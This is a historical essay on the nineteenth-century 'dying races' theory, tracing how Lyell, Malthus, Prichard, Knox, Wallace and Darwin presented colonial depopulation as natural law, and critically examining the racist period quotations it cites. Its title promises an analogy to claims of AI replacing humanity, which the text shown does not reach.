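# The "dying races" claim: how colonial extinctions were presented as natural, and what this says about claims that AI will naturally replace humanity

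## What the dying-race claim said and where it was made

The dying-race claim was the belief that Indigenous peoples were certain to die out on contact with Europeans, whatever anyone did. Historians of Australia call it the doomed race theory. From about 1800 until the 1950s, people who agreed on little else made this claim in Britain, the United States, and Britain's colonies in Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere. Indigenous populations in these places did fall steeply, but the people who made the claim rarely distinguished the decline they had observed from the extinction they predicted.

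James Barnard, a vice-president of the Royal Society of Tasmania, stated the claim unusually concisely in January 1890, in a paper on the Tasmanians for the Australasian Association for the Advancement of Science's meeting in Melbourne. The association printed the paper in its *Report of the second meeting*. In *The Doomed Race*, the historian Russell McGregor uses the paper's opening sentence to introduce the whole subject.

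Barnard said it had "become an axiom" that, under "the law of evolution and survival of the fittest", "inferior races" had to "give place to the highest type of man". An axiom is a statement that people reason from without proving it, so he was telling his colleagues that the matter no longer needed evidence. "Survival of the fittest" was the philosopher Herbert Spencer's phrase for natural selection, and "fittest" meant best suited to the surroundings. Many Victorians took it to mean simply best, and so did Barnard, who ranked races from "inferior" to "highest". The phrase "give place" describes people leaving without mentioning anyone who might have forced them out. Barnard also called the law "adequate to account for" the falling numbers of Aboriginal people "before the march of civilisation". If the law was a sufficient explanation, nobody had to ask about shootings, hunger or infection.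 McGregor found that scientists of the time did very little research into the physical causes of Aboriginal deaths, and none of it was systematic.

Barnard's sentence runs four claims together:

- The decline claim: Indigenous numbers are falling.
- The extinction claim: they will go on falling until nobody is left.
- The necessity claim: a law, whether of God or of nature, makes this unavoidable.
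- The progress claim: the replacement of one people by another is an advance for humanity.

A person could accept that a population was declining without concluding that it would die out. Watkin Tench and David Collins, officers who came to New South Wales with the first British convict ships in 1788, saw smallpox devastate the people around Port Jackson the following year. McGregor (1997) notes in *Imagined Destinies* that neither wrote about extinction. A century later, observers routinely took decline as a sign of extinction. The Marlborough Times, a New Zealand newspaper, took the Māori census of 1881 as showing that "a race of mankind is rapidly passing away". The extinction claim could be made even when population estimates rose. In 1912 the anthropologist Baldwin Spencer raised the accepted estimate of the Aboriginal population of Australia's Northern Territory from 20,000 to nearly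 50,000, and in the same report declared that these people were "dying out with great rapidity".

### From stage theory to a law of nature

The dying-race claim grew out of stage theory, which had at first implied the opposite. French and Scottish Enlightenment writers developed the theory in the eighteenth century. It held that all societies pass from savagery through barbarism to civilisation, and it defined each stage by how people got their food: savages hunted, barbarians herded animals from place to place, and civilised people farmed and traded. Europeans had long thought themselves superior to hunters. McGregor explains that the new idea was to treat this superiority as a difference in time, so that living hunters were seen as examples of what Europeans' own ancestors had been like.

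On this view, anyone could advance. Tench ranked Aboriginal society very low, but he thought the individuals he knew had sharp minds, and he attributed the whole difference between them and his readers to "the fortuitous advantage of birth". Peter Cunningham, a naval surgeon, argued that people take up farming only when food runs short, and that food had never run short in New South Wales.

Colonists lost confidence that they could "civilise" Aboriginal people as their attempts disappointed them. In 1814 Governor Lachlan Macquarie opened a school for Aboriginal children at Parramatta and offered land to adults who would farm it, but neither scheme worked as he had hoped. Barron Field, a judge of the colony's Supreme Court, decided that Aboriginal people would never become civilised. In 1825 he published verses recommending that the colonists leave the Aboriginal man alone: "So in the eye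 of Nature let him die." McGregor finds that the expectation of extinction grew as faith in Aboriginal abilities declined. This fits the theory, in which a people that belongs to an early stage of history and cannot leave it has no place in the present. In *Dark Vanishings*, the literary historian Patrick Brantlinger (2003) describes the result as assigning whole peoples to "a futureless past".

By the 1830s most colonial writers in Australia accepted that extinction was coming, and many attributed it to God's will. In the second half of the century, after Darwin, scientists attributed it to natural law instead. McGregor writes that the theory consolidated from about 1880. It weakened between the two world wars, and by 1939 Australian commentators were evenly split on whether extinction was inevitable, though some continued to believe it was until at least the 1950s. New Zealanders began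 to abandon the theory earlier. *European ideas about Māori*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, dates the change to about 1914, by which time the rise in Māori numbers was undeniable.

The prediction stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. McGregor regards the evolutionary version as little more than the old belief in newly fashionable language, with the added respectability of science. Believers had reached the conclusion decades before they had the law, which counts against Barnard's picture of it as drawn from that law.

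### The places

In the United States, the poet Philip Freneau was writing death songs for Indians in the 1780s. By 1826 the idea was common enough for the Cherokee Elias Boudinot to answer it in his speech *An Address to the Whites*, where he quoted the remark that the Almighty intended the extermination of the Indians. Brantlinger treats the belief as the ideological basis of the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the law used to expel the eastern nations to lands west of the Mississippi.

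Europeans also predicted the extinction of the Beothuk of Newfoundland, one of the cases in *Vanished* (2025), Sadiah Qureshi's history of extinction. When a woman named Truganini died in 1876, colonists in Tasmania announced that the island's Aboriginal people were extinct, and writers on mainland Australia then cited Tasmania as proof that Aboriginal people there would die out too. In New Zealand, the prediction was made before organised colonisation began. James Busby, a British official there, reported in 1837 that the death rate among Māori would before long leave the country "destitute of a single aboriginal inhabitant", according to *Images of Colonisation* (1993), a study of New Zealand's extinction sayings. Writers on the South Pacific islands made much the same prediction, with the mixture of celebration and mourning that Brantlinger finds in every case he examines.

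Most of these places were, or had been, settler colonies, whose incomers meant to stay and own the land. A trading post needs local people to trade with, whereas a settler colony needs their land. It gets that land by dispossession, which means taking land and livelihood from the people who hold them, by force, fraud, law or simple settlement. The dying-race claim let colonists describe the outcome of their own choices as the working of a natural law, so that nobody seemed responsible for it. Historians call this naturalisation. Writers often did it by making the dispossessed people the subject of the verb. J. A. Roebuck, a radical member of the British parliament, wrote in 1849 that when Europeans meet any other type of man, "that other type disappears". In 1872 the Reverend John George Wood, a popular writer on natural history, described "the lower race preparing a home for the higher".

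### Who believed it

The claim was useful to people taking land, but that does not explain why their critics believed it too. Brantlinger lists humanitarians, missionaries, scientists, officials, explorers, soldiers, journalists, novelists and poets among those who agreed that some or all "primitive races" would disappear, and he thinks the breadth of the agreement made it dangerous. The missionary Lancelot Threlkeld, who worked among Aboriginal people in New South Wales for thirty-five years and helped bring the Myall Creek massacre of 1838 to official attention, was quite sure that Aboriginal people would die out. The Polish explorer Paul Strzelecki mocked colonists who returned a verdict of death "by the visitation of God", and demanded regular rations for people whom settlement had left starving. But he also believed that Aboriginal people had "the sentence of extinction stamped indelibly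 upon their foreheads".

Men like these accepted extinction as inevitable but took no pleasure in it. Brantlinger calls their typical form of writing "proleptic elegy", a lament for people who are still alive. He argues that this mourning did harm, because the belief that savagery was vanishing on its own eased guilt and sometimes encouraged violence. McGregor is more wary of explaining the theory by guilt. He sees it as more than "a sop for disturbed consciences" because it followed from what educated people already thought about race and progress, and they would have found it convincing even if they had felt no guilt. Threlkeld is good evidence for McGregor's point. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a sincere belief can excuse a crime as well as a cynical one, or perhaps better.

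The belief also led its kinder adherents to ask for less. If nothing could save a people, reformers could seek only protection and food for the time remaining. *A doomed race?*, a short history on an Australian website about native title, describes how humanitarians in Australia gradually scaled down the "justice" they thought anyone could deliver.

Not everyone accepted the claim. George Grey, the explorer and later colonial governor, rejected the doomed race theory in Australia. In 1882 the physician Alfred Newman wrote in a paper that the disappearance of the Māori was hardly a matter for regret. According to the University of Auckland's account of him, the paper scandalised Māori and much of New Zealand's scientific community.

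### What "extinct" meant

A few months before the Melbourne meeting, Barnard (1889) argued in *Notes on the Last Living Aboriginal of Tasmania* that the colonists were wrong to think Truganini had been the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. He said one was still living, Fanny Cochrane Smith of Port Cygnet, aged about 55. In the same opening paragraph he mentioned that she had six sons and five daughters, all alive, but he did not count them as Aboriginal because their father, William Smith, was a white sawyer.

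The rest of Barnard's paper concerns Smith's parentage. A police magistrate had called her a "half-caste" in 1882, and she had been described the same way in a deposition she signed at about thirteen. Barnard countered with letters from a medical superintendent who had known her as an aboriginal girl, and discussed the shade of her skin and the effect of combing on her hair. Tasmania's parliament had doubled her pension to about £50 a year and voted her title to 300 acres, on the ground that she was the last survivor of her race. The anthropologist Henry Ling Roth was unconvinced, and recalled in *Aborigines of Tasmania* that he had asked readers of the journal *Nature* to withhold judgement until more proof appeared. Roth then spent years working with Edward Burnett Tylor, the leading British anthropologist of the day, on a theory that took Tasmanian extinction as a fact. Taylor (2016) reconstructs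 their collaboration from their letters in *The First Stone and the Last Tasmanian*. Throughout the dispute over whether there was one Tasmanian left or none, Smith's eleven children were not counted.

Strzelecki had proposed, as a biological mechanism for extinction, that an Aboriginal woman who had borne a child to a European could no longer conceive with a man of her own people. But Smith's mother, Sarah, had four children with a white sealer and then three with her Aboriginal husband. Barnard recognised in his paper that this was strong evidence against Strzelecki's claim, and he quoted an earlier historian's comment that a natural law predicting extinction could not hold if it had exceptions of that kind. Yet within months, in Melbourne, he presented another natural law predicting extinction, which he called an axiom.

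Barnard's way of counting was the usual one. McGregor writes that believers in the theory predicted that Aboriginal people would leave "none of the full descent", not that they would leave no descendants at all. Charles Dilke, an English traveller and politician, made the same reservation in 1868, when he forecast that in twenty years scarcely one Indian "of pure blood" would be alive in North America. The extinction claim can therefore mean either that a people will leave no descendants or that it will leave none whom colonists would class as unmixed. Intermarriage alone can bring about the second outcome, even while the community grows. When rising Māori numbers made the prediction hard to maintain in New Zealand, many people fell back on this weaker meaning. Te Ara records the expectation that Māori would survive only as a "golden tinge" on the skins of white New Zealanders.

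### The historians and the evidence

Brantlinger calls all the writing that predicted, explained or mourned the end of "primitive races" extinction discourse. His book covers 1800 to 1930, mainly in the British Empire and North America, and discusses the Irish Famine and the Pacific islands before the chapter *Darwin and After*. McGregor's *Imagined Destinies* has a narrower scope and works more closely from documents. It follows Australian scientists, missionaries and administrators from 1880 to 1939, with most of its administrative material from the Northern Territory. McGregor says it is a history of how white writers represented Aboriginal people, not of Aboriginal people themselves.

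Qureshi treats the extinction of species and the predicted extinction of peoples as a single history. In an interview with Maya Goodfellow (2025), *A billionaire will pay a lot of money to shoot a recreated being*, she stressed that colonists in North America saw Indigenous decline as God's natural law long before the theory of natural selection. She also connects this belief with the first national parks, whose campaigners pictured places such as Yosemite, where Miwok people had been living, as empty wilderness.

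The four claims need different kinds of record, because books about what colonists wrote cannot establish why people died or whether they died out. Scientific texts show the grounds educated believers gave for the necessity and progress claims. Speeches, laws and official reports can show people using the dying-race claim to take land or refuse rights, but seldom what they privately thought. Testimony from Indigenous writers, doctors and reformers shows whether people at the time could have known better. Only population counts can test the decline and extinction claims, and only if the reader knows whom the enumerators left out. Medical, archaeological and conflict records help test the necessity claim, because preventable deaths are poor evidence for a law of nature. Modern surveys and experiments can measure how a belief in inevitability affects people's judgement, but they can only test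 people alive today.

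## Scientific texts before Darwin

The geologist Charles Lyell (1832) wrote in *Principles of Geology* that the extermination of the Indians of North America and the Aboriginal people of Australia was about as certain as any future event could be. Charles Darwin did not publish *On the Origin of Species* until 1859. Writers before Darwin drew their reasons from fossil anatomy, political economy, geology and the study of colonies, and they disagreed about who or what was to blame.

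### Extinct animals

For most of the eighteenth century, naturalists doubted that a species could die out naturally. They knew people could destroy one, because hunters had killed off the dodo on Mauritius. But a natural extinction seemed to imply a flaw in God's design. It also contradicted the principle of plenitude, which held that every possible form of life exists at all times. McGregor describes the best-known picture of this idea, the Great Chain of Being, which ranked all creation in one continuous series from inanimate matter up to humans or even angels. An extinct species would leave a gap in the series. When fossil bones matched no known animal, naturalists could suppose that the animal had changed into something else or still lived somewhere unexplored. Thomas Jefferson, in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, suggested that giant beasts might yet be found in the unmapped American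 West.

The French anatomist Georges Cuvier removed most of the doubt that species could go extinct. He argued that the parts of an animal depend on one another so closely that an expert can infer the whole from a few bones. In 1796 he compared the remains of a fossil elephant with the Asian and African elephants, concluded that it was neither, and suggested that its species was extinct. By 1806 he had re-examined the elephants and added the mastodon. Cuvier attributed the extinctions to sudden upheavals of the earth's surface, which no creature could have prevented. He made no forecast about any human group in his elephant papers.

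Other writers soon applied the idea to people. Qureshi (2013) argues in *Dying Americans* that historians of the dying-race claim have overlooked how naturalists' acceptance of extinction as a normal part of nature made it available as an explanation for what was happening in the colonies. Before that, Jefferson, who doubted that nature let species vanish, had explained the decline of Virginia's tribes by particular events. He estimated that the tribes had fallen to about a third of their former numbers in sixty-two years. (Qureshi points out that he exaggerated the fall, because the census he used counted only warriors.) He attributed the decline to liquor, smallpox, war and "an abridgement of territory", and colonists had a hand in most of these.

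By the 1840s a writer could predict a people's extinction without mentioning such causes. In a conference abstract, Qureshi (2013) quotes a reviewer of an 1847 London show of San performers from southern Africa. The reviewer wrote that the San "must either become civilised or become extinct". He thought extinction was more likely and advised Londoners to see them while they could.

### Population and land

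In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus reasoned that an unchecked population doubles about every twenty-five years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in the same time. He concluded that certain forces, which he called checks, must keep the population within the food supply, and he classed most of them as vice or misery. In the much longer edition of 1803, he surveyed the checks among the peoples of the world, starting with hunters. For New South Wales, he relied on David Collins, an officer who had seen the smallpox of 1789. The checks Malthus identified there were hunger, epidemics, constant small wars, infanticide and the harsh treatment of women.

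These checks explained why hunting peoples were few, but gave no reason to expect them to disappear. On Malthus's principle, a population that suffers a disaster has more food per head afterwards and grows back. He remarked that within twenty years nobody could detect the effects of the great London plague. A people could go on shrinking only if its food supply shrank too. This happens when settlers take its land, and Malthus expected it in the United States, whose citizens would drive the Indians further and further back as the country grew, until none remained.

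Some of Malthus's contemporaries hoped that Europe could relieve its crowding by settling the emptier continents. Malthus replied that the right to exterminate even a thinly spread people, or to drive them into a corner where they must starve, would be "questioned in a moral view". The decent alternative was to teach the inhabitants to farm more intensively, which he warned would be slow. He thus treated extermination as a choice, but close to this objection he flatly predicted that Americans would do it anyway. Darwin later credited Malthus with giving him the key to natural selection, and the prediction survived better in that tradition than the objection did.

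### Colonies as a model for nature

Lyell wanted to explain how species die out without relying on Cuvier's upheavals. He first set out to show that whenever one species spreads, others lose ground. Spanish settlers had shipped a few cattle and horses to America, and Lyell quoted an estimate that twelve million cows and three million horses now lived on the pampas around Buenos Aires. On the island of Juan Fernández, the Spaniards released dogs to kill the goats that pirates were eating. The dogs multiplied and killed every goat they could reach, and then their own numbers fell.

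Lyell wrote that humans spread in the same way and would destroy species even faster as "the colonies of highly-civilized nations" moved over "unoccupied lands". He saw "no reason to repine". In taking the earth by conquest and holding it by force, people exercised "no exclusive prerogative", since every widespread species had done the same, even the rust fungus on wheat. The victims in this passage are animals and plants, but people already lived on the lands he called unoccupied. America and Australia were among the places where he expected population to grow fastest, and nineteen pages later he named their inhabitants as peoples whom colonists would exterminate.

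That later passage comes at the end of an argument against the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that species gradually change to suit their surroundings. Lyell answered that they would never have time to do so. If the climate of the upper woods on Mount Etna moved down to the coast, he argued, oaks and chestnuts would descend and crowd out the olives and lemon trees long before an olive could adapt to the cold. He called "the extirpation of savage tribes of men" by an advancing colony "a faint image" of a species' doom.

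Lyell argued from people to species. He assumed that his readers already knew colonists were wiping out tribes, and he used that knowledge to make the extinction of a species easier to believe. Qureshi is mainly concerned with borrowing in the other direction, from extinct animals to living peoples, and her plainest example, a paper that calls extinction a "necessary result" of contact between races, dates from 1864. Her thesis holds for the century as a whole, but in 1832 the dying-race claim supported the science of extinction at least as much as the science supported it.

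Lyell attributed the tribes' expected defeat to the colony arriving faster than they could change, rather than to any racial inferiority. He described the two races as "each gifted with equal capacities of improvement" and as members of a species that adapts better than any other. He argued that if such close equals could not coexist, two different species had no chance of doing so. He still expected the tribes' "speedy extermination" within "a few centuries", after which they would live on "only in poetry and tradition", and he did not ask whether anyone could restrain the colony.

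The 1850 edition of Lyell's *Principles* omitted the words about equal capacities but left almost everything else in the passage unchanged, including the claim that the tribes were certain to die out. A reader who hadn't seen the earlier version could now suppose that they would die out because of some deficiency of their own.

### Writers who blamed the colonists

James Cowles Prichard, a Bristol physician, had more reason than most to resist the claim. Historians have often called him the founder of physical anthropology, according to *James Cowles Prichard* on Theories of Race. He believed all humans belong to one species, opposed slavery, and was an early member of the Aborigines' Protection Society, which British humanitarians founded in 1837 as a parliamentary Select Committee was reporting on the treatment of native peoples. In 1839 he addressed the British Association for the Advancement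 of Science on the disappearance of human races, and that December the *Monthly Chronicle* published his *On the extinction of human races*.

Prichard wrote that wherever Europeans had settled, their arrival had been "the harbinger of extermination" to the native tribes. He traced this pattern back to the first farmer, Cain, who killed the first shepherd, Abel. Colonists were now spreading faster, he argued, because distance no longer held them back. He concluded that within another century most of the world's aboriginal nations might have ceased to exist.

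Prichard's reference to Cain presents colonisation as murder, but also as a crime as old as agriculture, which a society of well-meaning people could hardly expect to stop. He allowed that Christian nations might still intervene. If they did not think it their duty, he added, scholars should at least record the bodies, minds and languages of these peoples before it was too late. The British Association took up the second suggestion and appointed a committee, which included Darwin, to draw up a list of questions for travellers.

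Herman Merivale reached a similar position through economics. As professor of political economy at Oxford, he gave the lectures published as *Lectures on Colonization and Colonies* (1842) between 1839 and 1841. He began his discussion of native peoples by refusing to dwell on the "ferocity and treachery" of "civilized men, too often of civilized governments", saying that his audience could read about it in travellers' accounts and parliamentary reports. He said the present age was "rich almost beyond precedent in such enormities".

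Merivale then looked for a remedy. David McNab examines his two proposals in *Herman Merivale and the Native Question, 1837–1861* (1977). They were "insulation", which meant reservations, and "amalgamation", a gradual union of natives and settlers that would end in assimilation. Merivale doubted that reservations could last long against colonists who wanted the land, and concluded that native peoples must either merge with the settlers or perish. He thought the deaths could be prevented, but that native peoples would then survive only through descendants who were no longer a separate people.

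Merivale was also not confident that the route was open. In the following lecture he asked how anyone could "excite the mind of the savage to desire civilization", and answered that few would ever want it strongly enough to overcome "the indolence and the spirit of independence natural to their race". McNab maintains that Merivale's idea of race was cultural, came from the ethnography of his day, and did not rest on a theory of bodily inferiority. The phrase "natural to their race" fits that reading a little awkwardly, but writers in the 1840s used "race" loosely enough that McNab may be right.

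Merivale later became a senior official in the Colonial Office, where he had the chance to act on his views. In July 1853 the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society wrote to the minister about southern Africa. In a note on the letter, which McNab quotes, Merivale called it "a terrible account" that might shake people's faith in letting colonists and natives settle matters between themselves. Although he had named the culprits in his lectures twelve years before, he could not "conceive any likelihood of good arising from remonstrance", and advised great caution if the government did anything at all.

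### Race as the cause

"Race is everything", Robert Knox announced in *The Races of Men* (1850). Knox, an Edinburgh anatomist who had once served as an army surgeon at the Cape, held that races are fixed and that neither climate nor schooling alters them. In a lecture on the "Value of Monumental Records", he discussed chiefly the monuments of ancient Egypt, whose carved faces he thought he could still recognise. He also believed that races are natural enemies, and that the dark races are weaker in body and therefore in mind. He concluded that wherever fair races could live, they would exterminate dark ones, whatever treaties or missionaries might promise.

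Knox despised the promises. He thought colonisation was plunder and that the British were hypocrites to call it anything else, but he had no wish to stop it. The only limit he recognised was climate. He doubted that Europeans could thrive for long outside their own, so he expected much of tropical Africa to escape them. He was also sceptical that mankind improves. He therefore held the necessity claim in its harshest form, with little of the progress claim to soften it, which shows that the two did not have to go together.

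In *How race became everything*, Anderson and Perrin use the colonial encounter in Australia to explain why arguments from fixed race gained ground around 1850. They argue that Europeans had assumed all humans could rise above nature, and had treated farming as the proof. When Aboriginal people did not take up cultivation, colonists began to doubt that they could, which weakened the assumption of a single humanity. Cunningham's explanation that nobody farms until food runs short was in print throughout this period, and it did not appeal to race.

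Some writers had named God as the cause. The Reverend Thomas Atkins, who visited Tasmania in 1836, attributed the near-extinction of its people to a "universal law in the Divine government", according to *Patterns of Frontier Genocide*, a comparative history. But Atkins's book dates from 1869, so the intervening decades may have influenced his wording. By the 1850s American race theorists were combining the divine and natural explanations. The German anthropologist Theodor Waitz, whom Qureshi quotes, described an "American School" around the skull-measurer Samuel Morton and the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz, which taught that nature had predestined the lower races to extinction. Waitz observed that, if so, one ought to praise the white American for destroying the Indian, and "the pious manslayer" could take comfort in having obeyed the laws of nature. He published this in German in 1859,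 which shows that a reader at the time could see that the supposed law served as an excuse.

### The self-exterminating savage

In *Aboriginal Matters*, the introduction to *Dark Vanishings*, Brantlinger calls a stock figure of this literature the "self-exterminating savage". He writes that violence and disease were evident causes of Indigenous decline at the time. Many authors nevertheless gave more weight to savage customs, such as nomadism, warfare, infanticide, human sacrifice and cannibalism, which they held were destroying the people who practised them. Brantlinger calls this an extreme version of blaming the victim, and he counts this stereotype among both the causes and the effects of the deaths.

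The scientific texts only partly fit the idea that "savage" peoples were dying out because of their own customs. Malthus lists nearly all of these customs, but in his system they keep a population steady, and it is settlers who destroy it. Lyell blames the advancing colony, Prichard and Merivale blame Europeans outright, and Knox thinks customs matter very little compared with anatomy. The idea appears far more clearly in a story, Harriet Martineau's *Dawn Island* (1845), which Brantlinger's *Savage Endings* lists among the works for its study of theories before Darwin. Martineau, a popular writer on economics, imagined Pacific islanders reducing their own numbers by war, infanticide and sacrifice until a British ship arrives and offers them trade. In her story, the customs that Malthus thought kept populations steady are driving the islanders to extinction, and the Europeans rescue them.

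Brantlinger also describes a looser belief, that some races could not be civilised and would die out whatever customs they had. This fits Knox and the gloomier pages of Merivale, but not Prichard or Malthus, who expected whole peoples to vanish without supposing that those peoples were destroying themselves or were incapable of improvement. They took the colonists' behaviour as fixed. They assumed that settlers would keep coming, would want the land and would kill for it, and that no government would stop them for long. This too is naturalisation, applied to the people doing the killing. It allowed a writer to condemn a crime and predict its completion in the same paragraph, and it may explain why identifying the cause did so little to weaken the prediction.

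These authors were badly placed to know why people died. Lyell had not yet crossed the Atlantic when he predicted that the Indians would be remembered only in poetry. McNab notes that Merivale took his ideas about native peoples from written sources rather than from observation, and Prichard worked from Bristol on other people's reports. Knox had lived at the Cape, but he reasoned from anatomy, which could not show how many people had died of hunger, infection or gunshot. The books are good evidence that an educated person before 1859 could believe, and print, that a law of nature required whole peoples to die.

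## Evolutionary texts from Wallace and Darwin to 1914

In 1832 Lyell predicted that the tribes of North America and Australia would be extinct within a few centuries. Darwin made a similar prediction about the world's "savage races" in *The Descent of Man* (1871), placing their end at a date "not very distant as measured by centuries". Between these two forecasts, Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had published the theory of natural selection, which changed the explanation for the extinctions but not the prediction.

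The theory of natural selection starts from the fact that an animal's young differ slightly from one another and pass many of these differences on to their own offspring. Every species also produces more young than can survive. Individuals whose differences happen to suit their surroundings tend to live longer and leave more offspring, so the population changes over many generations. Lyell had compared colonies' destruction of tribes to the extinction of species, and a Darwinian could now call both the same process. This gave the necessity claim a mechanism, which explanations based on God's will or, in Knox's case, hatred between races had not supplied.

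### Wallace in 1864

Wallace's *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864) was the first attempt to explain human races by natural selection. He read the paper on 1 March to the Anthropological Society of London, a stronghold of polygenists, who held that the races are separate species. Their opponents, the monogenists, held that all humans belong to one species. Wallace hoped to show that each side was partly right.

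Wallace reasoned that a slight injury or short illness often kills an animal because healthy adults do not look after sick ones. People do, even in "the rudest tribes". They also divide the work, so that someone too slow to hunt can fish or gather fruit. They make warmer clothes when the climate gets colder and sharper spears to hunt bigger prey. He argued that selection therefore stopped acting on the human body and began to act on the mind, favouring tribes with more foresight, self-restraint and sympathy. He thought the bodily differences between races must date from before this change, when human ancestors could not yet speak. One could therefore say that mankind had a single origin if those ancestors counted as human, or that the races had always been distinct if they did not.

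Wallace concluded that the law that preserved "favoured races" also led to "the inevitable extinction of all those low and mentally undeveloped populations" that Europeans met. He listed the Indians of North America and Brazil, the Tasmanians, the Australians and the Māori. He argued that they were dying "not from any one special cause" but from an unequal struggle, and compared this to European weeds overrunning the native plants of North America and Australia.

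Wallace's argument does not support the word "inevitable". Earlier in the paper, he had argued that natural selection needs no direct observation because it must happen: nobody could deny that swift, healthy animals live longer on average than slow, sick ones. That is a fair argument for the general principle, but it doesn't show which of two human populations is better suited to a place, or whether the difference between them is inherited. Wallace treated a particular forecast as being as certain as the principle, though he offered no counts and no causes of death to support it.

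His own account of Europe also weakened his argument. He wrote that selection needs thousands of generations to remake an animal, yet he said Europeans had risen from "the wandering savage" in "a few centuries", and in a footnote he quoted a historian who compared New Zealand with Britain at the time of the Roman invasion. If the Britons had advanced so quickly, inherited superiority could hardly be the reason, and the Māori might do the same.

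Wallace ended by predicting that the "higher" races would displace the "lower" until a single race filled the world, with no member inferior to the noblest people then living. Government would wither away because nobody would need it, and the earth would become a paradise. The progress claim has seldom sounded more generous, but in his account most of the peoples on his list would die out before this paradise arrived. He believed that the paper's general idea was new, though he said that reading Herbert Spencer, especially *Social Statics*, had suggested it to him.

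Smith (1992), in *Alfred Russel Wallace on Spiritualism, Man, and Evolution*, notes that within a few years Wallace was arguing publicly that natural selection could not fully account for the higher human faculties, on which his 1864 forecast depended. By then Darwin had marked the sentence about inevitable extinction with a double line in his own copy, according to the historian Tony Barta.

### The gap between humans and apes

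Darwin's most quoted sentence on the subject comes from a chapter about classification. Critics of evolution had objected that no creature, living or fossil, bridged the gap between humans and apes. Darwin answered that such gaps occur throughout the animal kingdom, wherever related forms have died out. He predicted that this one would widen, because the civilised races "will almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races throughout the world", and the great apes would die out too. At the time, he thought, the gap lay between "the negro or Australian" and the gorilla. Later, with the gorilla gone, the nearest ape might be no higher than a baboon, while humans would, he hoped, be more civilised "even than the Caucasian".

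In that passage Darwin hopes that future people will be more civilised, but he expresses neither pleasure nor regret about the extermination. He was also franker than most writers about who would do the killing. Roebuck had written that the other type of man "disappears", whereas Darwin wrote that the civilised races would "exterminate" the others. But the forecast added little to his argument, since he had already pointed to the gaps separating the elephant and the platypus from other mammals. It reduced the destruction of whole peoples to another example of how extinction leaves gaps in the classification of animals.

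### Darwin's section on extinction

The next chapter contains a section on "the Extinction of the Races of Man". Darwin began by arguing that famine, war, infanticide and infant deaths, which Malthus had called checks, already hold down the numbers of every tribe. If one of these checks grows even slightly stronger, the tribe shrinks, and a more numerous neighbour then finishes it off by war, slaughter, slavery or absorption. When civilised nations meet "barbarians", he wrote, "the struggle is short", except where a deadly climate protects the inhabitants.

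Darwin was much less sure why these peoples declined. He called some causes "plain and simple" and others "complex and obscure". He wrote that farming destroyed the livelihood of people who "cannot, or will not, change their habits", and that new diseases and drink killed many. He also cited a Mr Sproat, who had watched the decline on Vancouver Island and thought people lost their motives for exertion and grew "bewildered and dull". McGregor points out that Darwin conceded in the first edition that the decrease and final extinction of races was "an obscure problem", and adds that the explanations Darwin's followers gave were no better and much less candid.

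Darwin repeated a remark by Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, that "savages" did not waste away before the Greeks and Romans, and that no ancient writer lamented their passing. Darwin called this "curious", but it should have troubled him more. If contact with a higher civilisation were fatal by natural law, it should have been fatal in Roman Gaul. Bagehot's observation suggests that something particular to modern colonisation was causing peoples to die out.

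The first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871) argued that a shrinking people would not recover, because those it called savages everywhere opposed any change of habits and so could not make up for a new check on their numbers. Darwin cut this reason from the second edition (1874) but kept the conclusion that "decreasing numbers will sooner or later lead to extinction".

Darwin probably cut it because he had changed his mind about the cause. H. H. Howorth, a correspondent, had drawn his attention to birth rates, and Darwin now held that in many cases "the most potent of all the causes" was lower fertility and sickly children. He thought a sudden change in a people's way of life brought this about, even when the new conditions did no harm in themselves. But he kept his earlier remark about people who would not change their habits, so in 1874 he was attributing the extinction of "savages"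 both to their refusal to change and to the effects of change.

Darwin's main example was Tasmania. Estimates of the population when colonists arrived ranged from 7,000 to 20,000, and Darwin wrote that the Tasmanians' numbers soon fell because they fought the English and each other. After the colonists' "famous hunt", 120 people remained, and the government shipped them to Flinders Island in 1832. By 1847 there were 46, and by 1864 only one man and three elderly women. Of the last nine women at Oyster Cove, where the government had moved them, only two had ever borne a child.

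These terrible figures do not justify Darwin's emphasis on infertility. By his own account, the Tasmanian population had already fallen by at least 98 per cent before the period in which he studied births. His informants also had simpler explanations for what happened afterwards. Dr Story thought the survivors would have raised more children if the colonists had left them to roam as before. A Mr Davis blamed their banishment and the "depression of spirits" that followed. Darwin quoted both men, but he classed exile and confinement as "changed conditions of life", a term he also applied to Hawaiians' adoption of European clothes. He added Māori figures from a government report, and for Hawaii he calculated a fall of 68 per cent between 1832 and 1872, although his own table gives about 60 per cent.

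Darwin explained the pattern by comparing people with animals. He noted that tame elephants seldom bred in India, and that American monkeys kept for years in their own countries rarely had young. He argued that the reproductive system was extraordinarily sensitive to changed conditions, though nobody knew why, and that people who suddenly changed their way of life became partly sterile "from the same cause" as the elephant and the hunting leopard. In his view, civilised races escaped this effect because, like domestic animals, they had grown used to variety. He thought mixed ancestry gave the same protection, and cited the descendants of Tahitians and Englishmen on Pitcairn Island. All 194 of them moved to Norfolk Island in 1856, and by 1868 they numbered 300, even though sixteen had gone back.

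Darwin compared the growth of the Pitcairn population with the fall of the Tasmanians from 120 to 46 and credited the difference to English blood. But the Pitcairn people were a free community, while the Tasmanians were exiles under government control. His comparison with elephants and monkeys that failed to breed in captivity was closer than he seems to have noticed, because the Tasmanians were also captive.

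### A tree and a ladder

McGregor attributes the problem to how evolutionists represented human history. In the *Origin*, Darwin had pictured life as a growing tree whose branches keep dividing. Some branches wither, and none is a central trunk toward which the others develop. Late nineteenth-century anthropologists instead thought the races had split apart long ago and had since advanced along the same course at different speeds. In their account, the slower races died out, leaving a single stem growing upward.

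On an evolutionary tree, an Aboriginal Australian and an English geologist are equally distant from their common ancestor. Both lines have been evolving for the same length of time, so neither person shows what the other's ancestors were like. Picturing evolution as a ladder instead makes the Australian an earlier stage of the Englishman, a "living fossil" whose survival into the age of steam seems anomalous and unlikely to last. W. L. Cleland, president of the Royal Society of South Australia, said in the late 1890s that the Aboriginal man must soon vanish, "for he is an anachronism". This was stage theory again, except that people were now thought to inherit their stage biologically.

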